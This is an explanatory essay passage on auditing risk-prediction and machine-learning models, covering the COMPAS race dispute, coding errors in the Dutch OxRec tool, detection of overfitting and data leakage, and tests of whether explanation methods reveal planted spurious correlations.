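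Rudin and colleagues then argued that ProPublica's analysis of race wrongly assumed a linear relationship between age and the score. Because black defendants were younger on average, a regression that models age incorrectly may attribute part of the effect of age to race. This criticism doesn't quite fit the regression that ProPublica published, which sorted defendants into three age bands (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45). But the bands have a similar weakness, grouping a 26-year-old with a 44-year-old even though the younger person scores about 0.74 points more on Rudin and colleagues' curve for general reoffending.

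The shape of the age curve can't be the whole explanation, however, because Tan and colleagues' mimic model could fit an age curve of any shape and still showed a difference by race. Rudin and colleagues' objection about missing inputs is therefore the stronger one.

They also subtracted the age curve from the general score and tried to predict the remainder from criminal history and age, with and without race. Adding race lowered the typical error of a linear model from 0.572 to 0.562 and lowered the error of three more flexible methods by similar amounts. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race once age and criminal history are known.

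Even this small an improvement is compatible with a noticeable effect of race. A difference of about 0.2 points between two equally large groups would produce it, because 0.572² − 0.562² is about 0.011, or a quarter of 0.21². Below the age of 33, 0.2 points corresponds to nearly four years of age. The test therefore gives good reason to doubt a large effect of race, but much less reason to rule out a moderate one.

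For every model of the score that used race, Rudin and colleagues found one without it that was almost as accurate, much like Chang and colleagues' two models of reoffending. When two models of a score fit about equally well and only one uses race, we can't tell from their accuracy which is closer to the real formula.

### What outsiders cannot settle about COMPAS

*Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes and answers the developer's published reply to Rudin and colleagues, written by its representatives Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza. Jackson and Mendoza call the guide's formula "clearly informal" and say that discussing how to transform the variables was beyond the guide's scope. Rudin and colleagues take this as a sign that age may indeed enter the score non-linearly. They add that practitioners could easily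 make the same mistake about a formula printed as an equation.

Jackson and Mendoza also corrected a factual error by Rudin and colleagues, who had found surprisingly little connection between the general score and criminal history. Rudin and colleagues had counted charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. When they switched to arrests, the relationship was somewhat clearer. An auditor with the formula would not have made this mistake, and the critics might never have discovered it without the developer's reply.

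In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant also disputes the size of the model, stating that most of the 137 items assess a person's needs and are not used in the risk score. Rudin and colleagues accept that the violence score uses at most 26 of them. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, Northpointe disclosed that its formula includes education and employment, but did not disclose how it calculates the score.

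The education and employment inputs are central to the dispute about race. If people with less education or no job get more points, and these disadvantages are more common among black defendants, the inputs can act as proxies that make scores differ by race. If the weights on those inputs are small, the apparent effect may come from errors in the reconstruction. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because they have neither the questionnaire answers nor the weights. Even with that information, they would have to decide whether using employment to predict crime is fair.

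Possible data errors are just as hard to check. Rudin and colleagues list people with long records of serious violence who got the lowest violence score, including one with 28 prior charges and a record of armed robbery. They suspect wrong or missing entries in the data. In another case, a prisoner refused parole found a mistake on his COMPAS form but couldn't show that it had changed his score.

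Jackson and Mendoza reply that every agency using the tools has full access to the variables, the logic and the scoring process. If so, a county could investigate these cases itself, but the people it scores and independent researchers cannot. By 2020 the company was trying to patent its model so that it could make it public, which Rudin and colleagues welcomed as a big change.

### OxRec and its faulty software

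OxRec, the Oxford risk of recidivism tool, is far easier to inspect. Researchers at the University of Oxford developed it in 2016, and the Dutch probation service adopted it in 2018 to help advise prosecutors and courts. Staff enter 13 facts about a person, such as sex, age, length of detention, education, income, neighbourhood and drug misuse. Each answer raises or lowers a sum by a fixed amount. In the version for violent offences, for example, being a woman subtracts 1.364 and misusing drugs adds 0.4117. A formula converts the sum into a probability of reoffending within one or two years. For offences of any kind, a probability below 30% counts as low risk and one above 50% as high.

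The Dutch Justice Inspectorate compared the probation service's software with the published research. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, published in February 2026, reports three errors, all present since 2018:

- The programmers had swapped the formulas for detained and non-detained people. This made the predicted risk too low for the first group and too high for the second.
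- The software treated people detained for less than six months as non-detained. Because of the swap, they got the formula for detained people after all, so this error had no further effect.
- The amount added for drug misuse, in the prediction of any new offence, was 0.512 instead of 0.571.

The last error is the smaller of the two that mattered. OxRec is a Cox model, in which the exponential of each coefficient is the amount by which a risk factor multiplies the rate of reoffending. Drug misuse should have multiplied the rate by 1.77, but the software used 1.67. It would have given a person whose risk should have been 40% a risk of about 38%.

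To measure the combined effect, the inspectors generated every possible combination of inputs, more than 2.9 million in all. They calculated each risk twice, once as the developers intended and once as the probation service did it:

| Risk category | Any new offence | New violent offence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |

The software thus put about 21% of the combinations in the wrong category for general reoffending, a figure that a member of parliament later quoted as about a quarter. Staff used OxRec more than 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. The share of people put in the wrong category may differ from 21%, because the simulation gives every combination equal weight, however rare it is among real people.

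The 21% also includes the effect of two inputs that the Dutch version left out on purpose, migration background and severe mental illness, because the inspectors compared it with the original tool, which uses both. The probation service had removed migration background because a direct distinction by ethnicity would violate the Dutch constitution. Part of the 21% therefore reflects differences from a version that the service could not lawfully have used. The inspectors don't report how much of the figure comes from the programming errors alone.

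### Swedish prisoners and Dutch suspects

Even with correct software, OxRec would not have been a good fit for the people it assessed. The developers estimated its weights from 37,100 people who were in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. The Dutch probation service used it in the 2020s on prisoners, people with other sentences and suspects who had not been convicted. The service also defined 11 of the 13 inputs differently. For example, having a job meant paid work in Sweden, but the Dutch service also counted volunteering and looking after children.

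External validation had revealed this weakness before the tool came into use. The developers tested OxRec on 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012, and its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. It also greatly overestimated how many would reoffend. The developers corrected the overestimate by lowering everyone's predicted risk by the same factor, which left the Swedish weights and the ranking of people unchanged. If drug misuse predicts reoffending less strongly in the Netherlands than in Sweden, the tool will still give it too much weight.

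The Dutch version made further errors because of how it handled its two missing inputs. It treated everyone as free of severe mental illness, so its estimates were too low for people with one. For migration background, it gave every person 30.75% of the original weight, because 30.75% of the Swedish prisoners had a migration background. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid accepts that there can be good reasons to drop an input, but says the developers should then re-estimate all the weights, since each weight depends on which other inputs are in the model. The service could have done this with the data it had collected since 2018.

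### Neighbourhood, income and origin

OxRec doesn't use migration background as an input, but it may contain proxies for it. Gijs van Dijck, a law professor in Maastricht, warned of this in 2020 after studying the research on which OxRec is based. He was concerned about the neighbourhood score, which the software derives from a person's postcode, because people with a migration background are concentrated in certain neighbourhoods. In Maastricht University's *Risk of ethnic profiling in recidivism prediction tool OxRec*, he says that nobody knew whether the model amounted to ethnic profiling. He advised the probation service to stop using it for the time being.

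The minister responsible replied that the neighbourhood score selects people by socio-economic status, not ethnicity. He also said that it made the predictions more reliable, according to Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Van Nispen* (2020), a record of questions in the lower house of parliament. The probation service defended the score differently, saying that it changes the predicted probability by only 0 to 2% on average. That undercuts the minister's claim about reliability, because an input with so little influence can hardly improve the predictions much. The inspectors later used the service's figure to make this argument.

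The tool's developers also emphasise that the effect is small. Each step on the ten-step neighbourhood scale raises the rate of reoffending by 3%, whereas drug misuse raises it by about 50%. But over the nine steps from the best neighbourhood to the worst, the 3% compounds to about 30%, which is enough to move some people into a higher category.

The developers also argue that the neighbourhood effect in the Swedish data stayed the same when they adjusted for immigrant status. This is good evidence that neighbourhood doesn't predict reoffending merely because it indicates who is an immigrant, but it doesn't show that the neighbourhood score affects all ethnic groups equally.

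Dutch equality law addresses unequal effects of this kind. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights classes neighbourhood and income as likely proxies for race or nationality. Under its rules, an organisation may use them only if it shows, among other things, that they substantially improve the predictions and that no reasonable alternative exists. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the probation service had never compared OxRec with a version without the two inputs, and concluded that the service's use of them was unlawful.

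In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie* (2026), the state secretary for justice says the inputs may discriminate indirectly, but ignoring such factors could make the estimates less realistic. The service is investigating and will remove an input only if it leads to an unjustified distinction. Neither Van Dijck nor the inspectors measured whether OxRec overestimates risk for people with a migration background. Reading the model revealed which inputs could act as proxies, but measuring their effect requires data on origin and reoffending.

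### Why the coding error lasted seven years

Publication of the formula made both discoveries possible. Van Dijck could identify the neighbourhood score as a possible proxy from the research papers alone. The inspectors could recognise 0.512 as an error only because the correct value, 0.571, was in print.

The researchers had published the model, but the error was in the probation service's software, so anyone who checked the published formula would have found no mistake. In 2020, a member of parliament asked the minister how much insight the service had into the source code. According to Tweede Kamer, the answer was that the developers had worked transparently and that anyone could read their articles. This was true of the model, but it did not show that the software matched the model. The inspectors examined the program code, its design documents and its version history.

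Somebody could have caught the errors simply by calculating one invented prisoner's risk by hand from the published formula and comparing it with the software's answer. The errors and omitted inputs made every prediction deviate from the intended one, although some deviations were too small to notice. The inspectors found that the service didn't have adequate software tests, regular validation or any one person responsible for its algorithms.

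Some accuracy checks would have missed the swap. Both formulas turn a higher sum into a higher risk, so swapping them doesn't change the ranking within either group, prisoners or people outside prison. An AUC calculated separately for each group would therefore have looked normal. Comparing predicted with actual reoffending rates in each group would have been much more likely to expose the problem.

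Staff who used OxRec every day were badly placed to notice errors because they saw the percentage and category but not the weights, so they couldn't tell which answers had produced a high score. A training podcast also told them that their own judgement was no more reliable than tossing a coin, which taught them to doubt themselves before the tool if a prisoner's score seemed oddly low. The service also uses three points-based tools for sex offences that show staff the points for each answer, and the inspectors found no programming errors in those. With so few tools to compare, this difference may be a coincidence.

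The inspectors told the probation service about their first findings in July 2025, and the service suspended OxRec on 12 February 2026. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Struijs* (2026), the state secretary explains that the service needed time to prepare new working methods and that suspending OxRec earlier would have been irresponsible. It is impossible to know whether the errors changed the service's advice or any court's decision, because staff combined the score with their own judgement and nobody can reconstruct what they would otherwise have recommended.

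## Can inspection reveal overfitting?

Ordinary overfitting is easy to detect without looking inside a model, by comparing its training and test scores. *Machine Learning Prediction of 90-Day Readmission and Mortality in General Internal Medicine* is a typical example. Its mortality models had AUCs between 0.930 and 0.996 during training, but only about 0.78 to 0.82 on the test patients. The paper attributes the drop to moderate overfitting.

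Inspection therefore has to reveal something that this comparison doesn't. It might show which part of a model is overfitted, or expose a flaw that the training and test data share. There is less evidence that inspection can do this than that it can detect shortcuts, and the best evidence concerns leakage.

### A random number in a decision tree

Suppose a hospital has records of eight patients, numbered 1 to 8 at random. Patients 1, 3, 5 and 7 died. Patients 1, 3, 4 and 5 had heart failure, so three of the four with heart failure died, compared with one of the four without it.

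A decision tree divides the patients by one input at a time, using the split that best separates those who died from those who survived. Here it splits first by heart failure, then by lottery number until everyone in a group has the same outcome. The finished tree is right about all eight patients, predicting death for those with heart failure unless their number is 4, and survival for the others unless their number is 7.

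Most software scores an input's importance by how much its cuts reduce impurity, which is 2p(1 − p) for a group in which a share p died. Impurity is 0.5 at the start, 0.375 after the cut on heart failure, and 0 at the end. Heart failure therefore reduces impurity by 0.125 and the lottery number reduces it by 0.375, so a meaningless number receives three-quarters of the importance.

Now suppose that the same death rates hold for new patients, half of whom have heart failure, and that they also draw numbers from 1 to 8. The tree is right about 69% of them. A tree that stopped after heart failure would be right about 75%. Permutation importance shows where the problem lies. It shuffles one column among the patients and measures how much accuracy falls on average:

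| Measure | Heart failure | Lottery number |
|---|---|---|
| Share of impurity reduction, original patients | 25% | 75% |
| Accuracy lost by shuffling, original patients | 37.5 points | 31.25 points |
| Accuracy lost by shuffling, new patients | 18.75 points | 0 points |

The drop from 100% to 69% already shows that the tree is overfitted. Comparing the last two rows also shows which input to delete.

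### Inflated importance in tree ensembles

The same thing happens in real data. Loecher (2020), in *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees*, trained a random forest of 100 trees to predict who survived the sinking of the Titanic. The inputs were age, sex, ticket class and a passenger ID number with no bearing on survival. By the default importance score, the ID accounted for a sizeable share of the total importance, even after Loecher shuffled the IDs at random. Each tree in a random forest learns from a random sample of the cases, so the cases left out, known as out-of-bag cases, can serve as its test set. The ID did not score highly on permutation importance computed from these cases.

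Inputs with many distinct values benefit most, because they offer more places to cut. In one of Loecher's simulations, only 5 of 50 inputs affected the outcome, and most of the useless ones had more distinct values than the useful ones. The default score ranked a useful input above a useless one only 10% of the time, far worse than guessing. That figure rose to 65% with permutation importance and 92% with the best of Loecher's out-of-bag corrections. *Integrating Random Forests and Generalized Linear Models for Improved Accuracy and Interpretability* (2023) calls the problem "differential optimism bias". Each extra cut fits a little more noise, so the scores are most inflated for the inputs that a forest cuts most often. *A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) puts an upper limit on the bias and proposes another out-of-bag correction.

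SHAP also gave weight to the passenger ID, even when calculated only on out-of-bag passengers. The forest really does use the ID for new passengers as well as old ones, just as the tree above predicts survival for any new heart-failure patient who draws a 4. SHAP's result is therefore useful to someone looking for overfitting, although Loecher treats it as a fault in SHAP. But it can't show whether using the ID improves the predictions, because SHAP takes no account of the actual outcomes. When Loecher multiplied each out-of-bag SHAP value by the passenger's outcome before averaging, the ID's importance disappeared.

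With real data, nobody knows in advance which inputs are noise. Loecher describes one remedy, adding shuffled copies of the real inputs. A shuffled copy has as many distinct values as the original but no link to the outcome, so its importance score shows how high an input can score by chance.

### Jagged curves, unstable explanations and memorised cases

In an additive model, overfitting can appear as a curve that zigzags where there are few patients. Caruana and colleagues suspected overfitting when their pneumonia model's predicted risk fell above age 100. But some jumps in risk curves come from real treatment rules, so a jagged curve alone is weak evidence of overfitting.

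Refitting the model on random resamples of the patients helps distinguish a jump caused by a handful of patients, which tends to move or vanish, from one caused by a treatment rule, which should stay. If the hospital above repeated its lottery, the tree would probably still start with heart failure, but its other cuts would fall elsewhere. A stable pattern can still be misleading, because a leak or a scanner mark is present in every resample. Patterns can also change without overfitting, because when inputs are correlated, equally accurate models can rely on different ones.

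An explanation can also change because the explanation method is unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) examines methods that find a circuit, the set of units in a network responsible for recognising a class. It kept the network fixed, found each circuit again using different kinds of images, and measured the overlap between the two versions as the number of units in both divided by the number in either. Leaving out units whose role was unstable generally increased the overlap. So it makes sense to check how much an explanation changes when the model stays the same before attributing a change to the model.

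Influence rankings offer another sign of overfitting. A model has memorised a training case to the extent that its error on that case would rise if the case were left out of training. Koh and Liang's formula estimates this rise as −I(z, z)/n, with the same case z used for both training and testing. A prediction that depends on a few memorised cases is suspect, like the predictions for children that depended on four patients in Koh and Liang's experiment. But *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks* (2026) cites evidence that memorising unusual examples can improve predictions for rare groups. If a hospital has seen only three patients with some disease, any useful prediction for the fourth has to depend heavily on those three.

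### Leakage found through an implausible input

Leakage raises the test score along with the training score, so the gap between them doesn't reveal it. The blood-pressure model that Kapoor and Narayanan describe, from *Prediction of Incident Hypertension Within the Next Year*, used the records of more than 1.5 million people in Maine. It had a reported AUC of 0.917 on past data and 0.870 on a harder test, data from the following year. In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) examined the importance ranking in that paper's appendix and found that five of the six most important inputs were drugs for high blood pressure. The model may mostly have been finding people who already had the condition but no recorded diagnosis.

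The ranking doesn't show how much of the 0.870 came from the drugs, and Chiavegatto Filho and colleagues asked for the figure without them. They measured the effect of a similar leak in a model that predicted which COVID-19 patients would enter intensive care. One input was mechanical ventilation, which usually starts only after a patient is admitted there. Removing it lowered the AUC from 0.76 to 0.64 and the share of positive predictions that were correct from 49% to 17%.

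The clearest case of inspection exposing a problem comes from cancer research. A 2020 paper in *Nature* reported that 32 of 33 cancer types had distinctive microbes, and that most of its models could identify a cancer from its microbes with 95% to 100% accuracy. Gihawi, Ge and colleagues became suspicious because many of the models relied on organisms that made no sense in human disease, including marine species and species known only from extreme environments (*Major data analysis errors invalidate cancer microbiome findings*, 2023).

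They found that the original team had counted millions of fragments of human DNA as bacterial. They also found that a step meant to remove technical differences between batches of samples had leaked the cancer type into the data by giving many types their own distinctive values. For example, the most heavily weighted input in one model of adrenocortical carcinoma was a virus absent from all 79 samples of that cancer. The adjustment had turned 71 of the 79 zeros into exactly 3.078874655, and only 77 of the other 17,546 samples had a value that low.

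Gihawi and colleagues then selected 12,803 tumour samples and 66 microbes for which every raw count was zero, and trained classifiers on the adjusted values. Half of the 32 classifiers detected at least 94% of the samples of their cancer, and 14 performed as well as or better than the originals. This experiment is the real proof, since the raw data contained no information. They say that the implausible microbes led them to look more closely but were not a fatal flaw in themselves. By then more than a dozen other studies had used the data. Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article linking microbial DNA* (2024) reports that the *Nature* paper was retracted in June 2024.

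Sometimes researchers know about the leak first and use importance scores to illustrate it. Ramadan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, predicted deaths in hospital from billing codes alone, which staff finalise only after the patient has left or died. They tested the models on later admissions of patients who were not in the training data, and the AUCs were still between 0.971 and 0.976. The most important codes included palliative care and do-not-resuscitate orders. Of 92 published models that predicted an outcome of the same hospital stay, 37 used billing codes, although the database's documentation warns against it.

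One of the models also gave high importance to the code for a scratched cornea. Ramadan and colleagues suggest this is because doctors record such minor problems when a patient is stable. Few readers would have recognised the code as a leak.

### Leaks that look plausible

Leakage is harder to notice when the input makes medical sense, because people expect to see that input ranked as important. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a systematic review, found that many models detect the disease from the same laboratory tests that doctors use to define it.

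*A leakage-controlled and SHAP driven machine learning framework* (Shetty, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) shows both the value and limits of inspection. The researchers trained models to distinguish four respiratory conditions, including wheeze, in 1,121 children. They masked the names of the conditions in the doctors' notes, but SHAP still gave unusually high importance to the chest examination notes. These contained phrases such as "wheeze present", so the researchers removed them.

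However, their printed formula fills in missing values with the average among patients with the same diagnosis. The formula may be a misprint, because the text describes ordinary averages. If the software followed it, every filled-in value would carry information about the diagnosis, and SHAP would attribute that information to a medically plausible input such as serum bicarbonate, one of the model's main predictors.

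Kapoor and Narayanan's running list at Princeton University gives a rough idea of how often an importance ranking could help. Only 7 of its 41 entries mention inputs that the model should not have had, although one of those is a review in law that found problems in 156 of 171 papers. The others describe faults such as duplicate cases in the training and test data, or using the test data to choose the inputs. These faults usually don't produce a noticeably strange input, though a processing error sometimes does, as in the cancer study.

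Kapoor and Narayanan also re-examined four papers on predicting civil war, which had reported that complex models clearly beat logistic regression. All four had leaks, and correcting them removed any substantial advantage. Three of the leaks came from how the researchers had filled in missing values, and only the fourth came from inputs that stood in for the outcome. Kapoor and Narayanan found the errors by reviewing code. They wrote in their 2022 survey that nobody could have caught them by reading the papers, and they proposed that researchers fill in a form explaining why each type of leakage is absent.

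### Looking for memorisation inside a network

Some researchers look for overfitting in a network's internal calculations. Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied grokking in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), which is still cited in work on circuits such as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026). Grokking happens when a network first memorises its training examples and starts to get new ones right only after much more training. Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small network did a simple kind of arithmetic, and could then measure the mechanism growing gradually before accuracy on new examples jumped. These measures depended on knowing the mechanism, which researchers rarely know for a network trained on medical records.

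Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, do not need it. Their method uses curvature, which describes how sharply a network's error rises when its weights change. A part of the weights that stores one memorised image matters a great deal for that image but hardly at all for others, so its average curvature over many images is low. A part that many images use has a higher average. Merullo and colleagues divide the weights into components and rank them by

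λᵢ × μⱼ,

where μⱼ is large if typical inputs strongly activate the component, and λᵢ is large if the error is sensitive to the component's output. Deleting the components with the smallest products should mostly remove memorised material.

To test this, they gave 10% of an image classifier's training images random labels, which the network could learn only by memorising them. The deletion reduced the share of random labels the network reproduced from 81.6% to 3.5%, and raised the share of those images it labelled correctly from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on held-out images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, compared with 77.2% for a network trained only on correct labels. This is good evidence that the method separated memorised labels from general knowledge in this network.

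The method separated memorisation from other abilities less cleanly in a language model. Deleting low-curvature components cut the model's exact recitation of memorised training passages from 99.9% to 3.4%, and its logical reasoning stayed at 95–106% of the original level. But arithmetic fell to 66–74%, and recall of facts to 74–86%. Low-curvature components can therefore hold useful but specialised knowledge as well as memorised noise. Merullo and colleagues also needed examples they knew the models had memorised to choose which layers to edit.

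A related measure might help detect memorisation during training. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) tests this on networks that generate images. It compares the loss curvature on training images with that on held-out images and proposes stopping training when the relative difference peaks. By that point, however, the networks had already memorised a great deal. The method also still requires a held-out set.

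### Does any internal measure predict failure better than a held-out set?

None of this work shows that an internal measure predicts ordinary overfitting better than a held-out set does. This is unsurprising, because a held-out set directly measures performance on similar new cases. Internal measures are more likely to outperform it when the new cases differ in kind from those in the held-out set.

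In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses as valid or invalid. In the training data, valid strings had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and were properly nested, while invalid ones met neither condition. A network could therefore succeed by counting or by checking the nesting. All 270 were at least 99% accurate on held-out strings. On strings such as ")(", where the two rules disagree, some networks classified by count, others by nesting, and a few by the first symbol alone.

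Li and colleagues then looked at attention heads while the networks processed familiar strings. In some networks, a head's weights distinguished the positions where closing parentheses outnumbered opening ones. Those networks were more likely to follow the nesting rule on the unfamiliar strings. Inspection therefore revealed something the held-out scores could not, because the scores were nearly the same for all the networks.

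The heads did not always cause the behaviour they predicted. When Li and colleagues forced every head to spread its attention evenly, networks with one type of head followed the nesting rule less often, but those with another type followed it more often. The same change lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average. Lee and colleagues rate attention patterns as not falsifiable, reproducible or predictive, but the heads in Li and colleagues' study did predict behaviour, which is a counterexample on the last point, at least for toy tasks. The setting also favoured inspection because Li and colleagues knew both rules in advance, and anyone who suspects that a network is counting can test it on ")(".

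*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) uses a language model's internal features to predict whether individual answers will be right. On familiar kinds of input, features with a causal role in the answer did about as well as the model's own confidence score, or slightly better. When the kind of input changed, they were more reliable than features without a causal role. Such predictions could help flag doubtful answers, which a single held-out score for the whole model can't do.

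Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, rank whole models. They find the circuit that a network uses for each class in pictures of different styles and calculate

CAS = (average similarity of the same class's circuits across styles) − (average similarity of different classes' circuits).

A network gets a high score if it uses much the same circuit to recognise dogs in photographs and sketches, but a different circuit for horses. For 48 image classifiers, the ranking by this score had a correlation of 0.88 with the ranking by accuracy on a style left out of training. The best of three older measures, which compare activations instead of circuits, reached 0.58. Banerjee and colleagues also prove that the score recovers the true ranking with enough styles, but the proof assumes that more robust networks have higher scores, which they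 support with experiments.

Held-out accuracy might also rank the 48 classifiers well, so beating the older measures doesn't show that the score beats held-out accuracy. The score compares circuits across styles, so anyone who can calculate it presumably has pictures in several styles. They could train on some styles and test on another, much as a hospital group can hold back all the patients from one site.

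## Do explanation methods find flaws that researchers have planted?

With a real model, nobody knows for certain which features it uses, so it is hard to check whether an explanation is right. DeGrave and colleagues' heatmaps highlighted the markers on COVID-19 scans, but they may have missed other features that mattered just as much. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting a flaw, for example by adding a hospital tag to the training images of one class and training a network on them. They can then confirm that the network uses the tag, and they know which pixels a correct explanation should highlight. They can also train a second network on the original images to see whether its explanations raise a false alarm. Koh and Liang did something similar when they deleted records of children from their hospital data, but they tested only one method on one flaw.

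### A tag, a stripe and a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested heatmaps, concept tests and influence rankings on three tasks. The networks classified a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, the severity of arthritis from a knee X-ray, or a dog's breed from ten options. The researchers planted a flaw by giving the images of only one class a small hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. In the hand X-rays this was the pre-puberty class, so a network could recognise that class by the letters "MGH" alone.

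A network may ignore a planted correlation, so the researchers measured its reliance with a spurious score. They took images that had no flaw and that the network did not assign to the flawed class, added the flaw, and counted how many switched to that class:

spurious score = P( f(x with flaw) = c | f(x) ≠ c ),

where f(x) is the network's answer for image x and c is the class that carried the flaw in training. If adding the tag to 160 such images moves 140 of them to "pre-puberty", the score is 0.875. Adebayo and colleagues treated a network as flawed if it scored above 0.85, and as normal if it scored below 0.1 for every class and all three flaws. Their results therefore apply to very strong shortcuts, and a weaker one would presumably be harder to detect.

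They then compared explanations in three ways:

- **Known flaw.** They explained the flawed network's predictions on images with the flaw, and compared the result with the correct explanation, which marks only the flaw.
- **Unknown flaw.** They explained both networks' predictions on images without the flaw. If the two explanations look alike, they give an inspector who has only such images no reason to worry.
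- **False alarm.** They explained both networks' predictions on images with the flaw. If the normal network's explanation resembles the flawed network's, an inspector may blame a tag that the network ignores. A variant compares the normal network's explanation directly with a map that marks only the flaw.

For heatmaps, the comparison used structural similarity, a score of how alike two images look. Adebayo and colleagues regard 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows how closely the heatmaps of hand X-rays matched a map of the flaw alone:

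| Heatmap method | Tag, network relies on it | Tag, network ignores it | Blur, network relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad (average over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.13 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the network relied on it, and the results for the stripe were similar. But the methods also highlighted the tag, only somewhat less, when the network ignored it. On the dog pictures, the plain gradient matched the tag better for the normal network (0.76) than for the flawed one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it, but it is a good reason to remove the tag and see whether the prediction changes.

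The heatmaps mostly missed the blur, with scores no higher than 0.35 on any task. This result is in some doubt because another table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on hand X-rays. However, the paper cites an earlier assessment by Zhou and colleagues that found attribution methods ineffective for flaws people cannot see.

The figures for unknown flaws are harder to interpret. On images without the tag, heatmaps from flawed and normal networks had a similarity of 0.64 to 0.75 for guided backpropagation and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other methods. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods would reliably alert an inspector. But by their own rule of thumb, 0.32 to 0.42 is weak similarity, so those methods' heatmaps did differ. The difference may be useless in practice, because an inspector rarely has a normal copy of the network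 for comparison, and a changed heatmap of an untagged hand does not reveal that a tag is the cause.

### Concept tests and influence rankings

For the concept test, TCAV, a radiologist marked six regions of the hand that doctors use to judge bone age, such as the wrist. The researchers also made concepts from the planted flaws. When they tested for these flaw concepts, TCAV detected the tag and the stripe but missed the blur. When they tested only the six medical concepts, the results were much the same for the flawed and normal networks. TCAV raised fewer false alarms than the heatmaps did.

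Adebayo and colleagues also tried a method that finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments. In principle, it could find the tag without anyone suspecting it first, but it isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and did not work for the stripe or the blur.

Influence rankings changed with all three flaws, including the blur. When the test image had the flaw, more of the top-ranked training images also had it for flawed networks than for unflawed ones. An inspector would still have to choose a test image with the flaw and notice what the training images had in common. The rankings could also be falsely reassuring, because they placed more training images from the correct class near the top for flawed networks, which normally suggests that a network has learned the class well.

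The paper's practical advice follows from these results. To check a suspected tag with a heatmap, an inspector should choose images that contain the tag and explain the score for the class it is supposed to indicate. An inspector who doesn't suspect the tag has no reason to make either choice.

### Would people reject the flawed model?

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 participants to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious signals. Participants saw the model's predictions, either alone or with one type of explanation, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the model for use. The median ratings were:

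| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence ranking | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only participants who had received a warning and saw TCAV results rejected the flawed model. TCAV may have helped them because it can score the suspected flaw by name, whereas people have to interpret a heatmap themselves.

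The explanations were of some use to the other participants. Without a warning, those who saw heatmaps or TCAV results gave the flawed model a median rating one point lower than the normal one, while those who saw only predictions gave the two models the same median rating. But a one-point difference in medians is a rough measure. Participants who received a warning but no explanation rated the flawed model higher than the normal one.

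### Do explanations contain information that people can't see?

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the three measures are hard to interpret and can't be compared between types of explanation. They tested the measures with artificial heatmaps for a network that tells hearts from ovals and relies on a planted stripe. Two of the measures barely distinguished ideal heatmaps from pure noise. On the measure for known flaws, ideal heatmaps scored 1.000 and noise scored 0.965. On the measure for unknown flaws, ideal heatmaps scored 0.991 and noise scored 0.996. The problem may be less severe on other images, since Adebayo and colleagues found almost no similarity between two images of random noise.

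Cardozo and colleagues propose replacing the human inspector with a classifier that predicts whether an explanation came from a flawed network. For each type of flaw, they trained 100 flawed and 100 normal networks. They then trained the classifier on explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations of the remaining 30. They score each explanation method by the classifier's test accuracy, where 50% is chance.

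The idea comes from information theory. If half the explanations come from flawed networks, the lowest average loss that any such classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

1 − D,

where D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. D is 0 if flawed and normal networks produce the same explanations equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same one. The trained classifiers usually fell short of this limit, so Cardozo and colleagues reported accuracy instead.

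The researchers used simple pictures of two- and three-dimensional shapes, and the planted flaw was a square, a stripe or noise over the whole image. With heatmaps from integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on the two-dimensional shapes and at least 98.7% of the time on the three-dimensional ones. It was right 68% to 89% of the time with influence rankings, and 57% to 74% of the time with a method that extracts concepts from the network.

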